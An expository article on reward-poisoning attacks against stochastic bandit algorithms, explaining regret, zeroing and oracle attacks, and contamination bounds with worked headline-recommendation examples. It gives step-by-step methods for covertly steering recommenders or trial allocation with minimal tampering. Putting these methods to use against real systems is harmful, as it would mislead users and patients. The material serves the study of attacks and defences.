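# Data poisoning of stochastic bandit algorithms: how little reward contamination forces linear regret

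## Bandit algorithms, regret and the attacker

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options, observes the reward from each choice, and tries to maximize its total reward while still learning which option is best. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because the problem resembles that of a gambler with a limited number of coins and several machines with unknown payout rates. Websites use these algorithms to select news articles and advertisements, and researchers have proposed them for assigning patients to treatments in clinical trials. Data poisoning means tampering with the data from which an algorithm learns. An attacker targeting a bandit algorithm usually alters the rewards before they reach the algorithm, so that good options look bad and the algorithm settles on a poor one. Since 2018, researchers have studied theoretically how much tampering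 this takes. For the standard algorithms, the amount grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices the algorithm makes.

A stochastic bandit problem has K options, called arms. Each arm i has a fixed reward distribution with an unknown mean μ_i. In each of T rounds, where T is called the horizon, the algorithm chooses ("pulls") one arm and receives one reward from it. The algorithm can learn about an arm only by pulling it, and each pull of a poor arm earns less on average than a pull of the best arm would.

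Regret is the name for that price. Write μ* for the highest mean, Δ_i = μ* − μ_i for the gap between the best arm and arm i, and N_i(T) for the number of times the algorithm pulls arm i in T rounds. Then, as Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, set it out, the regret is the sum of the gaps weighted by the expected pulls:

R(T) = Σ_i Δ_i · E[N_i(T)]

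(Some authors compare the payoffs that the arms happened to produce instead of their means. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, call that version realised regret and the one above pseudo-regret. Pseudo-regret is never larger than the expected realised regret.)

The important property of regret is how fast it grows with the number of rounds, T. An algorithm that picks arms at random loses the same amount on average in every round, so its regret is linear, and a thousand times as many rounds produces a thousand times the loss. A good algorithm has logarithmic regret. Going from a million rounds to a billion raises the natural logarithm from 13.8 to 20.7, so the total loss goes up by half and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that, under mild assumptions, no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly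 than this. Auer and colleagues later showed that simple algorithms achieve logarithmic regret at every horizon, not only in the limit.

Logarithmic regret has a consequence that takes two lines to prove. Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, use it as a lemma. Suppose R(T) ≤ C log T for some constant C and all large T. No term in the sum above is negative, so each one alone must satisfy

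Δ_i · E[N_i(T)] ≤ C log T, and therefore E[N_i(T)] ≤ (C / Δ_i) log T for every suboptimal arm i.

A good algorithm pulls each bad arm only O(log T) times. But it estimates how good each arm is from the rewards it receives. If an attacker makes the best arm look bad, the algorithm will mostly stop pulling it, and the attacker then has to keep tampering only in the few rounds when the algorithm tries that arm again.

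### Three selection rules

Three algorithms turn up throughout this literature, and they differ in how they decide to go back and check.

UCB (upper confidence bound) pulls each arm once and from then on chooses the arm with the largest value of

average observed reward + √(8 ln t / N),

where t is the current round and N is the number of times UCB has pulled that arm so far. The square root is the exploration bonus. It shrinks as pulls of the arm accumulate, and it creeps upward for an arm that UCB neglects, so no arm ever drops out for good. The constant 8 is the choice of Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*. Auer and colleagues have 2 in its place, which halves the bonus, and Jun and colleagues use 3σ√(ln t / N), where σ measures the noise in the rewards. All of these have the form b√(ln t / N), and a larger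 b means more exploration.

For example, UCB with the bonus √(8 ln t / N) might choose between two headlines over a horizon of one million rounds. Readers click one headline 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, so the arms have means 0.6 and 0.4. Without an attacker, UCB keeps returning to the worse headline until its bonus falls to about the size of the gap, 0.2. Setting √(8 ln T / N) = 0.2 gives N = 8 ln T / 0.2², or about 2,760 pulls. Each pull loses 0.2 on average, so the regret is about 550, compared with 200,000 for showing the worse headline every time.

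This estimate ignores random noise and the better arm's own bonus, which is down to about 0.01 by the end. Counting that bonus would bring the number of pulls to roughly 2,500. Most of the pulls come early. By the same reckoning, with both bonuses counted, the worse headline takes a quarter of the first thousand rounds but under 2 per cent of the first hundred thousand. Auer and colleagues use the same expression differently. They prove that their version of UCB, whose bonus is half as large as the one here, pulls a suboptimal arm at most 8 ln T / Δ² times, plus a small constant, whereas here the expression is only an estimate. Either way, UCB explores generously compared with the Lai–Robbins lower bound, which is about 170 pulls for rewards of 0 or 1 with these means.

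Epsilon-greedy, a cruder algorithm, picks an arm uniformly at random with probability ε_t in round t, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. If ε_t stays constant, the regret is linear, because a fixed share of rounds goes to random arms. The rate is therefore usually lowered over time as ε_t = cK/t (capped at 1), with c constant. Each arm then gets a random pull with probability c/t in round t, which adds up to about c ln T random pulls over the whole run. Auer and colleagues prove that regret can then be logarithmic, but their guarantee requires choosing c using a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the runner-up, which is rarely known in advance. In their simulations, the performance of epsilon-greedy deteriorated fast when it was badly tuned. The random pulls happen regardless of past rewards, so an attacker who tampers with rewards can neither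 prevent them nor add to them.

Thompson sampling is a Bayesian algorithm that keeps a probability distribution for the mean of each arm, called the posterior, and updates it with every reward. In the version with normal posteriors that Xu, Wang and Singh (2024) start from in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, the posterior of an arm with k pulls is centred on (sum of its observed rewards)/(k + 1) and has variance 1/(k + 1). In each round the algorithm draws one random number from every arm's posterior and pulls the arm with the largest number. An arm with few pulls has a wide posterior, so its number is sometimes the largest. After 99 pulls the standard deviation is down to 0.1, and draws tend to fall closer to the centre. Thompson sampling can also achieve logarithmic regret, but this is not guaranteed. *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits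 Depends on Priors* (2013) proves it for normally distributed rewards under a suitable prior, the distribution with which the algorithm begins.

### The attack, step by step

Jun and colleagues put an attacker between the arms and the algorithm. Each round then runs as follows.

1. The algorithm chooses an arm.
2. The arm produces a reward, the true reward.
3. The attacker sees which arm it was and what it paid, and decides on an alteration, which may be zero.
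4. The algorithm receives the altered value, the observed reward, and updates its averages or posteriors with it.

The algorithm runs as though step 3 did not exist, but regret is still calculated from the true rewards. If a tampered record shows that a treatment worked when it did not, the patient is no better off, and regret includes the full loss.

Jun and colleagues, like Rangi and colleagues, assume that the attacker does not know the arms' means and has to estimate them from the rewards it observes as the algorithm runs. Xu and colleagues, who are designing a defence, assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the arms and the algorithm. Both choices are appropriate, because an attack is more worrying if it works with little information, and a defence is more valuable if it holds against a fully informed attacker.

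In large recommendation systems, one component picks the article, another logs the click and joins it to the article shown, and a third updates the policy. Jun and colleagues note that an attacker could change a reward during the joining step or during the transfer to the updating component. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) describes a news site that collects clicks all day and updates its algorithm at night, so an attacker could edit a full day of stored rewards. With that access, an attacker could push chosen articles at readers of one political camp, hide an important story, or steer patients in a trial towards one treatment. An outsider without access can still submit false feedback, such as fake reviews. Jun and colleagues present their cases as scenarios, and their experiments are small simulations.

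### Contamination and the number of attacks

Two quantities measure the tampering. Contamination is the sum, over all rounds, of the absolute difference between the true and the observed reward; many authors call it the attack cost. The number of attacks is the number of rounds in which the two differ at all. (Liu and Shroff, when they treat edits to stored data, use the square root of the sum of squared alterations instead, so their figures for that case are not comparable with the rest.)

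How total contamination relates to the number of attacks depends on whether rewards are bounded. Rangi and colleagues require every true and observed reward to lie between 0 and 1. A click, for example, is logged as 0 or 1, so a value of −40 would reveal the attack. No single alteration can then exceed 1, so total contamination cannot exceed the number of attacks. Jun and colleagues let rewards be any real number, with noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. They put no cap on an alteration, so one very large false reward can have the same effect as hundreds of small ones.

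A bound on contamination may hold in every run or only on average over runs. An attack with small expected contamination may still contaminate the rewards heavily in an unlucky run. Rangi and colleagues list attackers with a fixed budget separately from attackers with an expected budget because the known results for them differ.

### When an attack counts as successful

Rangi and colleagues call an attack successful if it makes the regret linear. The attacker usually does this by choosing a suboptimal arm, the target arm, and making the algorithm pull it in some constant fraction of all rounds. Liu and Shroff define the attacker's goal this way. If the target arm has gap Δ and receives a fraction p of the T pulls, the regret is at least pΔT.

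Jun and colleagues set a stricter test. The algorithm must pull the target arm T − o(T) times, so the share of rounds going to all other arms combined tends to zero as the horizon grows. Suppose that in the headline example an attacker keeps the worse headline on screen 30 per cent of the time at every horizon. The site's regret then grows linearly, reaching 60,000 over a million rounds. This attack passes the test of Rangi and colleagues but fails that of Jun and colleagues, because the better headline still gets 70 per cent of the rounds. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) applies the stricter test to a setting where each choice also affects which situation the algorithm faces next, with a target policy in place of a target arm.

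Both criteria require contamination to grow more slowly than T. Without this limit, an attacker could rewrite every reward and make any arm look best, so the result would be trivial. Because both criteria concern growth, a simulation at a single horizon can illustrate success but not prove it.

### Strong and weak attackers

The attacker in the four steps above is a strong attacker, which acts after seeing the chosen arm and its reward. A weak attacker must fix its alterations for a round, one for each arm, before knowing which arm the algorithm will choose. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) makes the same distinction. Terminology otherwise varies between papers. Wang and colleagues call the weak attacker a "medium adversary" and its tampering "corruption", reserve "attack" for the strong attacker's tampering, and use "weak" for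 an adversary that does not react to the algorithm's choices at all. Contamination is also measured differently for a weak attacker, as the largest alteration prepared for any arm in a round, whether or not the algorithm pulls that arm.

The order of moves can greatly change how much contamination an attack needs. Suppose the attacker lowers the better headline's reward by 0.4 on average, so that it appears to earn 0.2 against the other's 0.4. The gap is still 0.2 but now favors the other headline, so UCB pulls the better one about 2,760 times in a million rounds. A strong attacker alters rewards only in those rounds, for a total contamination of about 1,100. An attacker who cannot tell when the headline will come up has to prepare the alteration in every round, which brings the total to 400,000. Wang and colleagues use a similar comparison to argue that the two models are fundamentally different,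 although their definitions look almost alike.

Against UCB, though, the weak attacker is better off than the figure of 400,000 implies. UCB makes no random choices, so anyone who knows the rule and the rewards it has received so far can compute the next arm and save the alterations for the rounds that matter. The restriction on the weak attacker is a serious obstacle only when the algorithm randomises, and randomising gives no such protection against a strong attacker, who sees the random choice before acting. Which attacker is realistic depends on the system. Xu and colleagues argue for the strong one in recommendation systems, since a malicious user sees the recommendation before deciding on the feedback.

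## Any algorithm with logarithmic regret: hiding the rewards of every arm but one

A strong attacker can mislead any algorithm with logarithmic regret by replacing the reward with 0 whenever the algorithm pulls an arm other than the target. Rewards from the target arm are left unchanged. Rangi and colleagues propose this attack for rewards bounded between 0 and 1, and it requires the target arm's mean reward to be greater than 0. The attacker uses the same rule against every algorithm and does not need to know or estimate the mean of any arm.

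### Why zeroing works

The proof is a reduction. It turns the attacked problem into an ordinary bandit problem, and the algorithm's own regret guarantee does the rest.

The target arm A has mean reward μ_A. Under the attack, the algorithm receives arm A's true rewards, but a reward of 0 whenever it pulls any of the other K − 1 arms. These observed rewards come from fixed distributions on [0, 1], so they form an ordinary stochastic bandit problem. The algorithm observes nothing else, so it makes the same choices as it would on that problem without an attacker. In that problem, arm A is the best arm and every other arm has a gap of μ_A.

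Suppose the algorithm has a guarantee that its regret without an attacker is at most of order Σ_i log^α(T) / Δ_i^β, where α and β are at least 1. (For UCB both equal 1.) The guarantee covers every bandit problem, including the second one, where each gap is μ_A:

regret in the second problem = O((K − 1) log^α(T) / μ_A^β)

Each pull of a non-target arm loses exactly μ_A in the second problem, so this regret is also μ_A times the expected number of non-target pulls. Dividing by μ_A gives

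E[non-target pulls] = O((K − 1) log^α(T) / μ_A^(β+1))

The attacker alters rewards only on those pulls, by at most 1 each time, so the last expression bounds both the expected number of attacks and the expected contamination. This is Proposition 1 of Rangi and colleagues, who also prove that against UCB with bounded rewards, no attack succeeds if its contamination grows more slowly than log T. The algorithm pulls the target arm in all the other rounds. If that arm is suboptimal, the true regret is linear, and the attack also meets the stricter criterion of Jun and colleagues.

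The attack needs less contamination against an algorithm with a better regret guarantee, because an algorithm that identifies the best arm faster when rewards are uncorrupted also settles on the target arm faster when they are corrupted.

The proof requires the guarantee to cover the false problem. Epsilon-greedy's guarantee, for example, relies on a known lower bound on the gap. If the target's mean is below that bound, the guarantee does not cover the false problem and the proof does not apply.

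Proposition 1 also bounds contamination only on average over runs. An attacker with a fixed budget can still force linear expected regret if the budget is twice the expected contamination. Contamination is non-negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds twice its expected value in at most half of the runs. The attack therefore stays within budget in at least half of the runs, and linear regret in those runs is enough to make the expected regret linear.

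### The two headlines under attack

In the headline example, the attacker wants the site to show the worse headline. UCB compares that headline's average of about 0.4 with an average of 0 for the better one. It keeps returning to the better headline until that headline's bonus falls to about 0.4, which takes 8 ln T / 0.4² pulls, or about 691 in a million rounds. Readers click in 60 per cent of those rounds, or about 415, and the attacker erases the clicks. The other 276 rounds already have a reward of 0, so the contamination and the number of attacks are both about 415.

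The worse headline gets the other 999,309 rounds. Each of these rounds loses 0.2 clicks on average, so the regret is just under 200,000, compared with about 550 without an attacker. For every click the attacker erases, the site gets about 480 fewer clicks.

Over a billion rounds, the better headline gets 8 ln(10⁹) / 0.4² pulls, or about 1,036, and the attacker erases about 622 clicks, so fewer than one log entry in a million is false. The regret is now 200 million, a thousand times larger than before, while the contamination has grown by half.

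The attack is weaker when the target arm's mean reward, μ_A, is close to 0, because only that mean distinguishes the target from the other arms, whose rewards all appear as 0. For UCB, the bound on non-target pulls contains 1/μ_A². By the same estimate, UCB makes about 11,000 non-target pulls in a million rounds if the target's mean is 0.1, and about 44,000 if it is 0.05. If the mean is 0.01, as for an advertisement that one reader in a hundred clicks, the estimate is 1.1 million pulls, more than the whole horizon. At that point the target's own bonus matters too. With two arms, counting both bonuses, UCB would still pull the hidden arm in about 230,000 of the million rounds. The attack eventually succeeds for any mean above 0, but the horizon may have to be very long. If the mean is 0, the algorithm can't distinguish the target from the other arms.

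### Subtracting less

Reporting 0 every time is crude, and it seems to lower the rewards more than necessary, since a smaller reduction would already make the target arm look best. Jun and colleagues had earlier analysed two gentler attacks as baselines for the more sophisticated ones they then designed.

In the oracle attack, the attacker knows the true means. Whenever the algorithm pulls an arm i other than the target A, the attacker subtracts μ_i − μ_A + ε from the reward, for a small margin ε > 0, so that the arm's mean reward appears to be ε below the target's. If an arm is already that far below the target, the attacker leaves it alone. The reduction argument applies again because the target is the best arm in the altered problem, so an algorithm with logarithmic regret pulls each of the others only O(log T) times. The expected contamination is of order log T multiplied by the sum,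 over arms, of the amount subtracted per pull. Jun and colleagues call this attack impractical because a real attacker almost never knows the means.

The order-of-magnitude bound hides the effect of ε, which is large. A smaller margin makes each alteration smaller, but it also makes the arms harder to tell apart, so the algorithm keeps checking for longer. Against UCB in the headline example, the contamination is roughly

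(0.2 + ε) × 8 ln T / ε²

and this falls as ε rises. (An attacker who edits a click log cannot subtract 0.3 from a click, but can get the same average by deleting half of the clicks.) Cutting the better headline to 0.3 takes about 3,300 units of contamination over a million rounds, cutting it to 0.2 takes about 1,100, and cutting it to 0 takes 415. So zeroing is the cheapest of these attacks as well as the crudest. With bounded rewards it is also as far as the attacker can go.

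This depends on the algorithm exploring less when the arms' average observed rewards are further apart. Epsilon-greedy makes its random pulls regardless of the rewards, so once the target arm's average is safely the highest, reducing the other arms' rewards further doesn't make those pulls less frequent.

The other baseline, the constant attack, subtracts the same constant from every non-target reward. Jun and colleagues prove that it succeeds if and only if the constant exceeds the largest gap between any arm and the target. The expected contamination is then of order log T times the constant. With a smaller constant, at least one arm still appears better than the target, and the algorithm mostly pulls that arm.

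They simulated both cases against epsilon-greedy and UCB, using two arms with normally distributed rewards, means 1 and 0, and standard deviation 0.1. The attacker's target was the arm with mean 0, and each simulation ran for 10,000 rounds. With a constant of 1.2, the algorithms pulled the target in nearly every round. A constant of 0.8 is too small because it lowers the better arm's apparent mean only to 0.2, which is still above the target's mean of 0. The attacker also subtracts 0.8 every time the algorithm pulls the better arm. If the algorithm does so in nearly all of the 10,000 rounds, the contamination totals about 8,000 and the attack still fails.

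An attacker who uses the constant attack therefore has to know something about the largest gap. Jun and colleagues add that a constant large enough for one arm may change another arm's rewards far more than necessary. This is a fair objection for epsilon-greedy. It also holds for each individual pull under UCB, but the estimate above suggests that the reduction in the number of pulls outweighs the excess change per pull.

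When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can choose the constant without knowing the gaps, because no gap can exceed 1. The attacker could subtract 1 from every non-target reward and raise any negative result to 0. This makes every non-target reward 0, which is the zeroing attack.

Rangi and colleagues concede that zeroing may pull rewards down "too much". A headline that 60 per cent of readers would click will look odd to anyone who checks if it gets no clicks in 691 showings. In an appendix they give an alternative. The attacker tracks the average of each arm's true rewards and uses it to estimate how far the arm is above the target, erring on the high side to allow for sampling error. It then subtracts twice that estimate from the arm's reward. An arm that was above the target ends up at least as far below it. With this method, the bound on the number of attacks depends on the gaps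 between the arms and the target instead of on the target's mean.

With bounded rewards, this does not help when the target's average reward is very low. As written, the formula can push an observed reward below 0, which the paper's model forbids. An attacker who has to stay within the range can bring an arm's average down to 2μ_A − μ_i only if μ_i is at most twice μ_A. The apparent gap is then μ_i − μ_A, which is at most μ_A, so the target stands out no more clearly than it does under zeroing. The attacker does gain a more plausible log. In the headline example, the better headline would appear to have an average reward of 0.2, and once the estimates had settled, contamination would build up at the same rate as in the 1,100-unit attack.

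### Raising the target's rewards

An attacker could also leave the other arms alone and raise the target's rewards. Jun and colleagues point out that this always takes linear contamination, because a successful attack makes the algorithm pull the target in almost every round, and the attacker would have to raise the reward each time.

In the headline example, instead of zeroing the better headline's rewards, the attacker could record a click every time the site shows the worse headline. The worse headline then appears to earn 1 per round, against 0.6 for the better one. The apparent gap is 0.4, the same as under zeroing, so by the same estimate UCB pulls the better headline about 691 times. But the attacker now adds 0.6 on average in each of the other 999,309 rounds.

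| Attack on UCB, one million rounds | Better headline appears to earn | Worse headline appears to earn | Pulls of the better headline | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle attack, margin 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | about 11,000 | about 3,300 |
| Oracle attack, margin 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | about 2,760 | about 1,100 |
| Zeroing | 0 | 0.4 | about 691 | about 415 |
| Raising the target to 1 | 0.6 | 1 | about 691 | about 600,000 |

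The last two attacks affect the algorithm in the same way, but one takes more than 1,400 times as much contamination as the other. Simulations by Jun and colleagues also show that contamination grows linearly when the attacker raises the target arm's rewards and logarithmically when the attacker lowers the other arm's.

### Any regret, not only logarithmic

The reduction also works for algorithms whose regret is not logarithmic. Suppose an algorithm's regret without an attacker is at most R(T) on every bandit problem. Under zeroing, the regret in the false problem is μ_A times the number of non-target pulls, so the expected number of such pulls is at most R(T)/μ_A, and so is the expected contamination. If the regret is at most 2,000 over a million rounds, the algorithm pulls the better headline at most 5,000 times on average, and the attacker erases at most about 3,000 clicks on average.

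*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves a law of this kind for the broader setting of linear contextual bandits. There, a list of d numbers describes each option, and the option's mean reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The algorithm has to learn the weights, and the options may change from round to round. If an algorithm's expected regret without an attacker is at most R(T) on every such problem, then contamination of order R(T)/d is enough to make its regret linear on some problem.

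Their proof extends an argument by Bogunovic and co-authors from two dimensions to any number. It compares two noiseless problems that the algorithm cannot tell apart. Both have d fixed options, each with its own weight, so they are in effect ordinary bandit problems with d arms.

In the first problem, nobody alters the rewards. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1/4 and every other arm gives 1/8. Each pull of another arm adds 1/8 to the regret, so an algorithm with regret R(T) makes at most 8R(T) such pulls on average. At least one of the d − 1 other arms therefore gets at most 8R(T)/(d − 1) pulls on average. By Markov's inequality, that arm gets at most 16R(T)/(d − 1) pulls in at least half of all runs.

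In the second problem, this neglected arm gives a reward of 3/8, which makes it the best. Whenever the algorithm pulls it, the attacker reports 1/8 instead, which adds 1/4 to the total contamination. The algorithm therefore receives exactly the rewards it would have received in the first problem and makes the same choices. In at least half of all runs, it still rarely pulls the best arm over the whole horizon, and it loses at least 1/8 each time it pulls a different one.

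For example, with eleven arms, a million rounds and a regret guarantee of 1,000, the algorithm can make at most 8,000 suboptimal pulls in the first problem. The neglected arm therefore gets at most 800 pulls on average, and at most 1,600 in half of the runs. Falsifying 1,600 rewards by 1/4 each takes 400 units of contamination. The regret in those runs is at least (1,000,000 − 1,600)/8, or about 125,000.

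He and colleagues state the theorem for worst-case regret, which in their setting cannot be lower than order d√T, so as stated it concerns contamination of at least order √T. But the proof uses the regret guarantee only on the first problem, where every gap is 1/8. If an algorithm has logarithmic regret on that problem, logarithmic contamination is enough to force linear regret, in line with Proposition 1.

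Later papers state the law more simply. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, states that a strong attacker can force linear regret on any low-regret algorithm using contamination that grows more slowly than T. Wang and colleagues, citing Zuo as well as He and colleagues, state the result for ordinary bandits: if an algorithm has regret R(T) without an attack, then some attack with contamination of order R(T) makes its regret linear. An algorithm can therefore be made harder to attack, in the sense of requiring more contamination, only by weakening its regret guarantee when there is no attack.

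This law and Proposition 1 differ in which problems they cover. He and colleagues show that for every algorithm there is some problem on which an attack with little contamination succeeds, but they choose the problem to suit the algorithm, and a real attacker cannot choose the true rewards. Zeroing works on whatever problem the attacker faces, for any target arm with a mean above 0, although it may take a great deal of contamination if that mean is tiny.

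### Why so little contamination is enough

One cause is that a low-regret algorithm rarely pulls an arm it has rejected. It needs only a little data to guard against bad luck. The chance that the better headline gets no clicks in its first n showings is 0.4ⁿ, which is about one in a million for fifteen showings and below one in a billion for twenty-three. Because each uncorrupted showing multiplies this chance by 0.4, a number of showings proportional to log T is enough to make such errors rare over T rounds.

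An attacker can make the better headline look worthless for fifteen showings by erasing about nine clicks, and for another eight by erasing about five more. Logarithmic regret depends on the assumption that a run of consistently misleading rewards is extremely unlikely, but an attacker can produce one with contamination proportional to its length.

The other cause is that a rejected arm produces no uncorrupted data that could correct the mistake. In most rounds the algorithm does not pull the arm, and when it does, the attacker falsifies the result. Meanwhile the algorithm gathers a huge amount of uncorrupted data about the target, but this data only confirms that the target earns 0.4 and contains no information about the better headline. The same asymmetry explains why raising the target's rewards takes so much contamination. The algorithm pulls that arm constantly, and each uncorrupted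 reward would move the average back towards the true value.

The attacker must stay for the whole run. Suppose it stops at the millionth round of the headline example. By then UCB tries the better headline only about once every 20,000 rounds. But the next time it does, the headline has a 60 per cent chance of getting an honest click, and one click raises its average by more than the extra pull reduces its bonus. UCB then pulls it again immediately, more clicks follow, and the better headline usually takes over soon. The attacker can prevent this only by hiding the reward every time UCB returns to that headline. These returns become very rare, with about 345 between the millionth round and the billionth, or one every 2.9 million rounds on average.

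## UCB when rewards can be changed without limit

Zeroing took 415 units of contamination in the headline example because no observed reward could fall below 0. An attacker who can report any number can mislead UCB with much less contamination. One sufficiently bad false reward lowers an arm's average so far that UCB does not pull it again within the horizon, and the required contamination grows only like the square root of log T.

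The first attack of this kind, by Jun and colleagues, does not require the attacker to know the arms' means. It targets their version of UCB, which uses the bonus 3σ√(ln t / N), and assumes that both UCB and the attacker know the noise level σ.

### Estimating how far to push an arm down

The oracle attack subtracts the true gap plus a margin. An attacker who doesn't know the gap can compare the arms' average true rewards, which it sees, but these averages are noisy, especially early in the run. Jun and colleagues allow for the noise with a confidence width:

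β(N) = √( (2σ² / N) · ln(π²KN² / 3δ) )

Here N is the number of rewards in the average, and δ is the failure probability the attacker accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's average true reward stays within β(N) of the arm's mean in every round.

The formula for β(N) follows from Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of N rewards differs from the true mean by η or more with probability at most 2 exp(−Nη² / 2σ²). Setting η = β(N) makes this bound 6δ / (π²KN²). The sum of 1/N² over all N is π²/6, so the probability of failure is at most δ/K for each arm and at most δ for all K arms together. The formula doesn't depend on the horizon, so the guarantee holds however long the run lasts. With two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the width β(N) is 0.31 after one reward, 0.053 after a hundred and 0.0008 after a million.

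The attacker does nothing in the first K rounds and nothing when UCB pulls the target arm A. Whenever UCB later pulls another arm i, the attacker lowers the new reward by the smallest amount that achieves

observed average of arm i ≤ average of the target − 2β(N_A) − Δ₀

where N_A is the number of times UCB has pulled the target and Δ₀ is a margin that the attacker chooses. The rule needs two widths because the target's average can move. It may be β too high now and β too low later, which is a fall of 2β. (Later errors are no larger, because β shrinks as pulls accumulate.) With 2β subtracted, arm i stays at least Δ₀ below the target's average until UCB next pulls it.

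The alteration has a closed form. Suppose UCB has now pulled arm i N times. Let S be the sum of its N true rewards and P the contamination that the attacker has already spent on it. The attacker subtracts

α = max(0, S − P − N · (average of the target − 2β(N_A) − Δ₀))

from the newest reward. S − P is the observed total that the arm would have if the attacker left this reward alone, and the last term is the highest total that the rule permits.

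The attacker cannot edit rewards that UCB has already received, so it must make the whole correction through the newest one. Suppose UCB pulls an arm for the second time, the arm's average true reward is 1 above the target's average, 2β is 0.6 and Δ₀ is 0.1. The arm's average must fall by 1.7, so the attacker subtracts 3.4 from the second reward. On the tenth pull, the same reduction with no earlier contamination would require subtracting 17. The attacker therefore needs to be free to report any number.

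### The effect of the margin

Write D_i for the amount by which arm i's mean exceeds the target's, or 0 if it does not. Theorem 2 of Jun and colleagues states that, for δ ≤ 1/2 and T ≥ 2K, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. UCB pulls each non-target arm at most

n = 2 + (9σ² / Δ₀²) ln T

times, and the total contamination is at most n · Σ_i (D_i + Δ₀), summed over the non-target arms, plus a smaller term for estimation error.

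UCB pulls arm i again only if the arm's bonus makes up for the margin, so 3σ√(ln t / N) must exceed Δ₀, which bounds the number of pulls N below 9σ² ln t / Δ₀². The attacker lowers the arm's average by at most D_i + Δ₀ + 4β(N). Two of the four β(N) widths are the deliberate allowance in the attacker's rule, and the other two cover arm i's true average being too high and the target's being too low. Multiplying this bound by N bounds the total contamination.

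With Δ₀ = σ, UCB pulls each non-target arm at most about 9 ln T times, and the total contamination is of order log T, as in the oracle attack. A larger margin Δ₀ lowers the total, as it does in that attack, until Δ₀ reaches about σ√(log T). Beyond that point, UCB already pulls each non-target arm only a couple of times, so a larger margin only makes the alterations bigger.

An attacker who knows the horizon can choose Δ₀ of that size from the start. Contamination is then of order Kσ√(log T), apart from log log factors, and the part that depends on the gaps no longer grows with T. Jun and colleagues point out that this attack needs less contamination than an oracle attack with a fixed margin, even though the oracle attacker knows the means. An oracle attacker who knows that the algorithm is UCB can match it by using the best margin, which, according to their supplement, also grows like √(log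 T). Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who doesn't know the horizon can do as well.

The attack was simulated on two arms with normally distributed rewards, in 100 trials of ten million rounds each. UCB pulled the target arm in all but 2 rounds under attack, but only 156 times without an attacker. Contamination fell as the margin rose, and late in the runs it grew almost linearly with log t.

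The two remaining pulls are far fewer than the 147 the theorem permits for Δ₀ = σ. This is because UCB has hardly pulled the target when the attacker first alters a reward, so β is near its maximum and the attacker pushes the other arm's average reward down by much more than Δ₀. With σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that average ends up about 0.62 + Δ₀ below the target's. Ignoring noise, any Δ₀ above roughly 0.23 then keeps UCB from pulling the arm again in all ten million rounds. With a smaller Δ₀, UCB eventually pulls it again, and the slow logarithmic growth begins. Jun and colleagues saw this pattern in their cost curves, with one large attack near the beginning and slow growth afterwards.

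### Contamination as a function of the number of pulls

Suppose UCB has pulled an arm N times and the attacker wants it to stay away from that arm until round T. By then the arm's bonus will have grown to b√(ln T / N), where b is 3σ for the UCB above and √8 in the headline example. The target's own bonus will be close to zero. The arm's observed average must therefore lie below the target's by at least b√(ln T / N), whereas its true mean lies above the target's by the gap Δ. The attacker has to lower the average by the sum of the two, and lowering an average of N rewards by some amount takes N times that amount in total:

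contamination ≈ N·Δ + b·√(N ln T)

Zuo (2020) derives this estimate in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, an early draft of the paper on near-optimal attacks introduced above, and concludes that the attacker should let UCB pull the other arms as few times as possible. Both terms increase with N. More pulls shrink the bonus in proportion to 1/√N, but they shrink the effect of one altered reward on the average faster, in proportion to 1/N.

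In the headline example, with a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, the formula gives these figures (supposing that the click log accepts any number):

| Pulls of the better headline | Average it must appear to earn | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 2,763 | 0.2 | about 1,100 |
| 691 | 0 | about 415 |
| 100 | −0.65 | about 125 |
| 10 | −2.9 | about 35 |
| 1 | −10.1 | about 10.7 |

The first two rows show the oracle attack with a margin of 0.2 and the zeroing attack. In the last row, UCB shows the better headline once, in its opening rounds, and the attacker reports a reward of about −10.1 in place of the click or non-click. UCB does not show that headline again in the million rounds. The attack uses 10.7 units of contamination on average, about a fortieth of what zeroing needs.

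The attacker doesn't need good estimates for this. A headline's true reward can't be below 0, so a reported reward of −10.6 works whatever the target's mean is, and requires about 11.2 units of contamination. For rewards without a known minimum, the draft adds a further multiple of σ to the margin to allow for noise.

The attacker does have to be present at the start. Jun and colleagues leave the first pull of each arm alone, so their attacker faces N = 2, and the formula gives 15.3 units instead of 10.7. If the attacker arrives after 100,000 rounds, UCB has already shown the better headline about 98,000 times, and the term N·Δ alone comes to 19,600 units.

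Once the false reward is in the record, the attacker can stop intervening. Under zeroing, it had to hide the reward each time UCB pulled the arm again. Here UCB does not pull the arm again until its bonus outgrows the deficit in its observed average, and the bonus grows extremely slowly. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, prove a general version of this result for UCB with bonus 3σ√(ln t / N). If an arm with N pulls has an observed average at least 2β + 3σδ₀ below the target's, then with high probability UCB does not select it again before round exp(Nδ₀²). In the headline example, extending the attack from a million rounds to a trillion raises the contamination only from 10.7 to 15.1.

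An attacker who underestimates the horizon loses control at about the round it planned for, and the attack's effect then fades quickly. Suppose the attacker has planned for a million rounds but the site keeps running. UCB tries the better headline again and gets an unaltered reward. The headline's average rises from −10.1 to about −4.8, while its bonus falls only from 10.5 to 7.4, so UCB pulls it again at once. After about 54 pulls in total, the average has passed 0.4 and the attack is undone.

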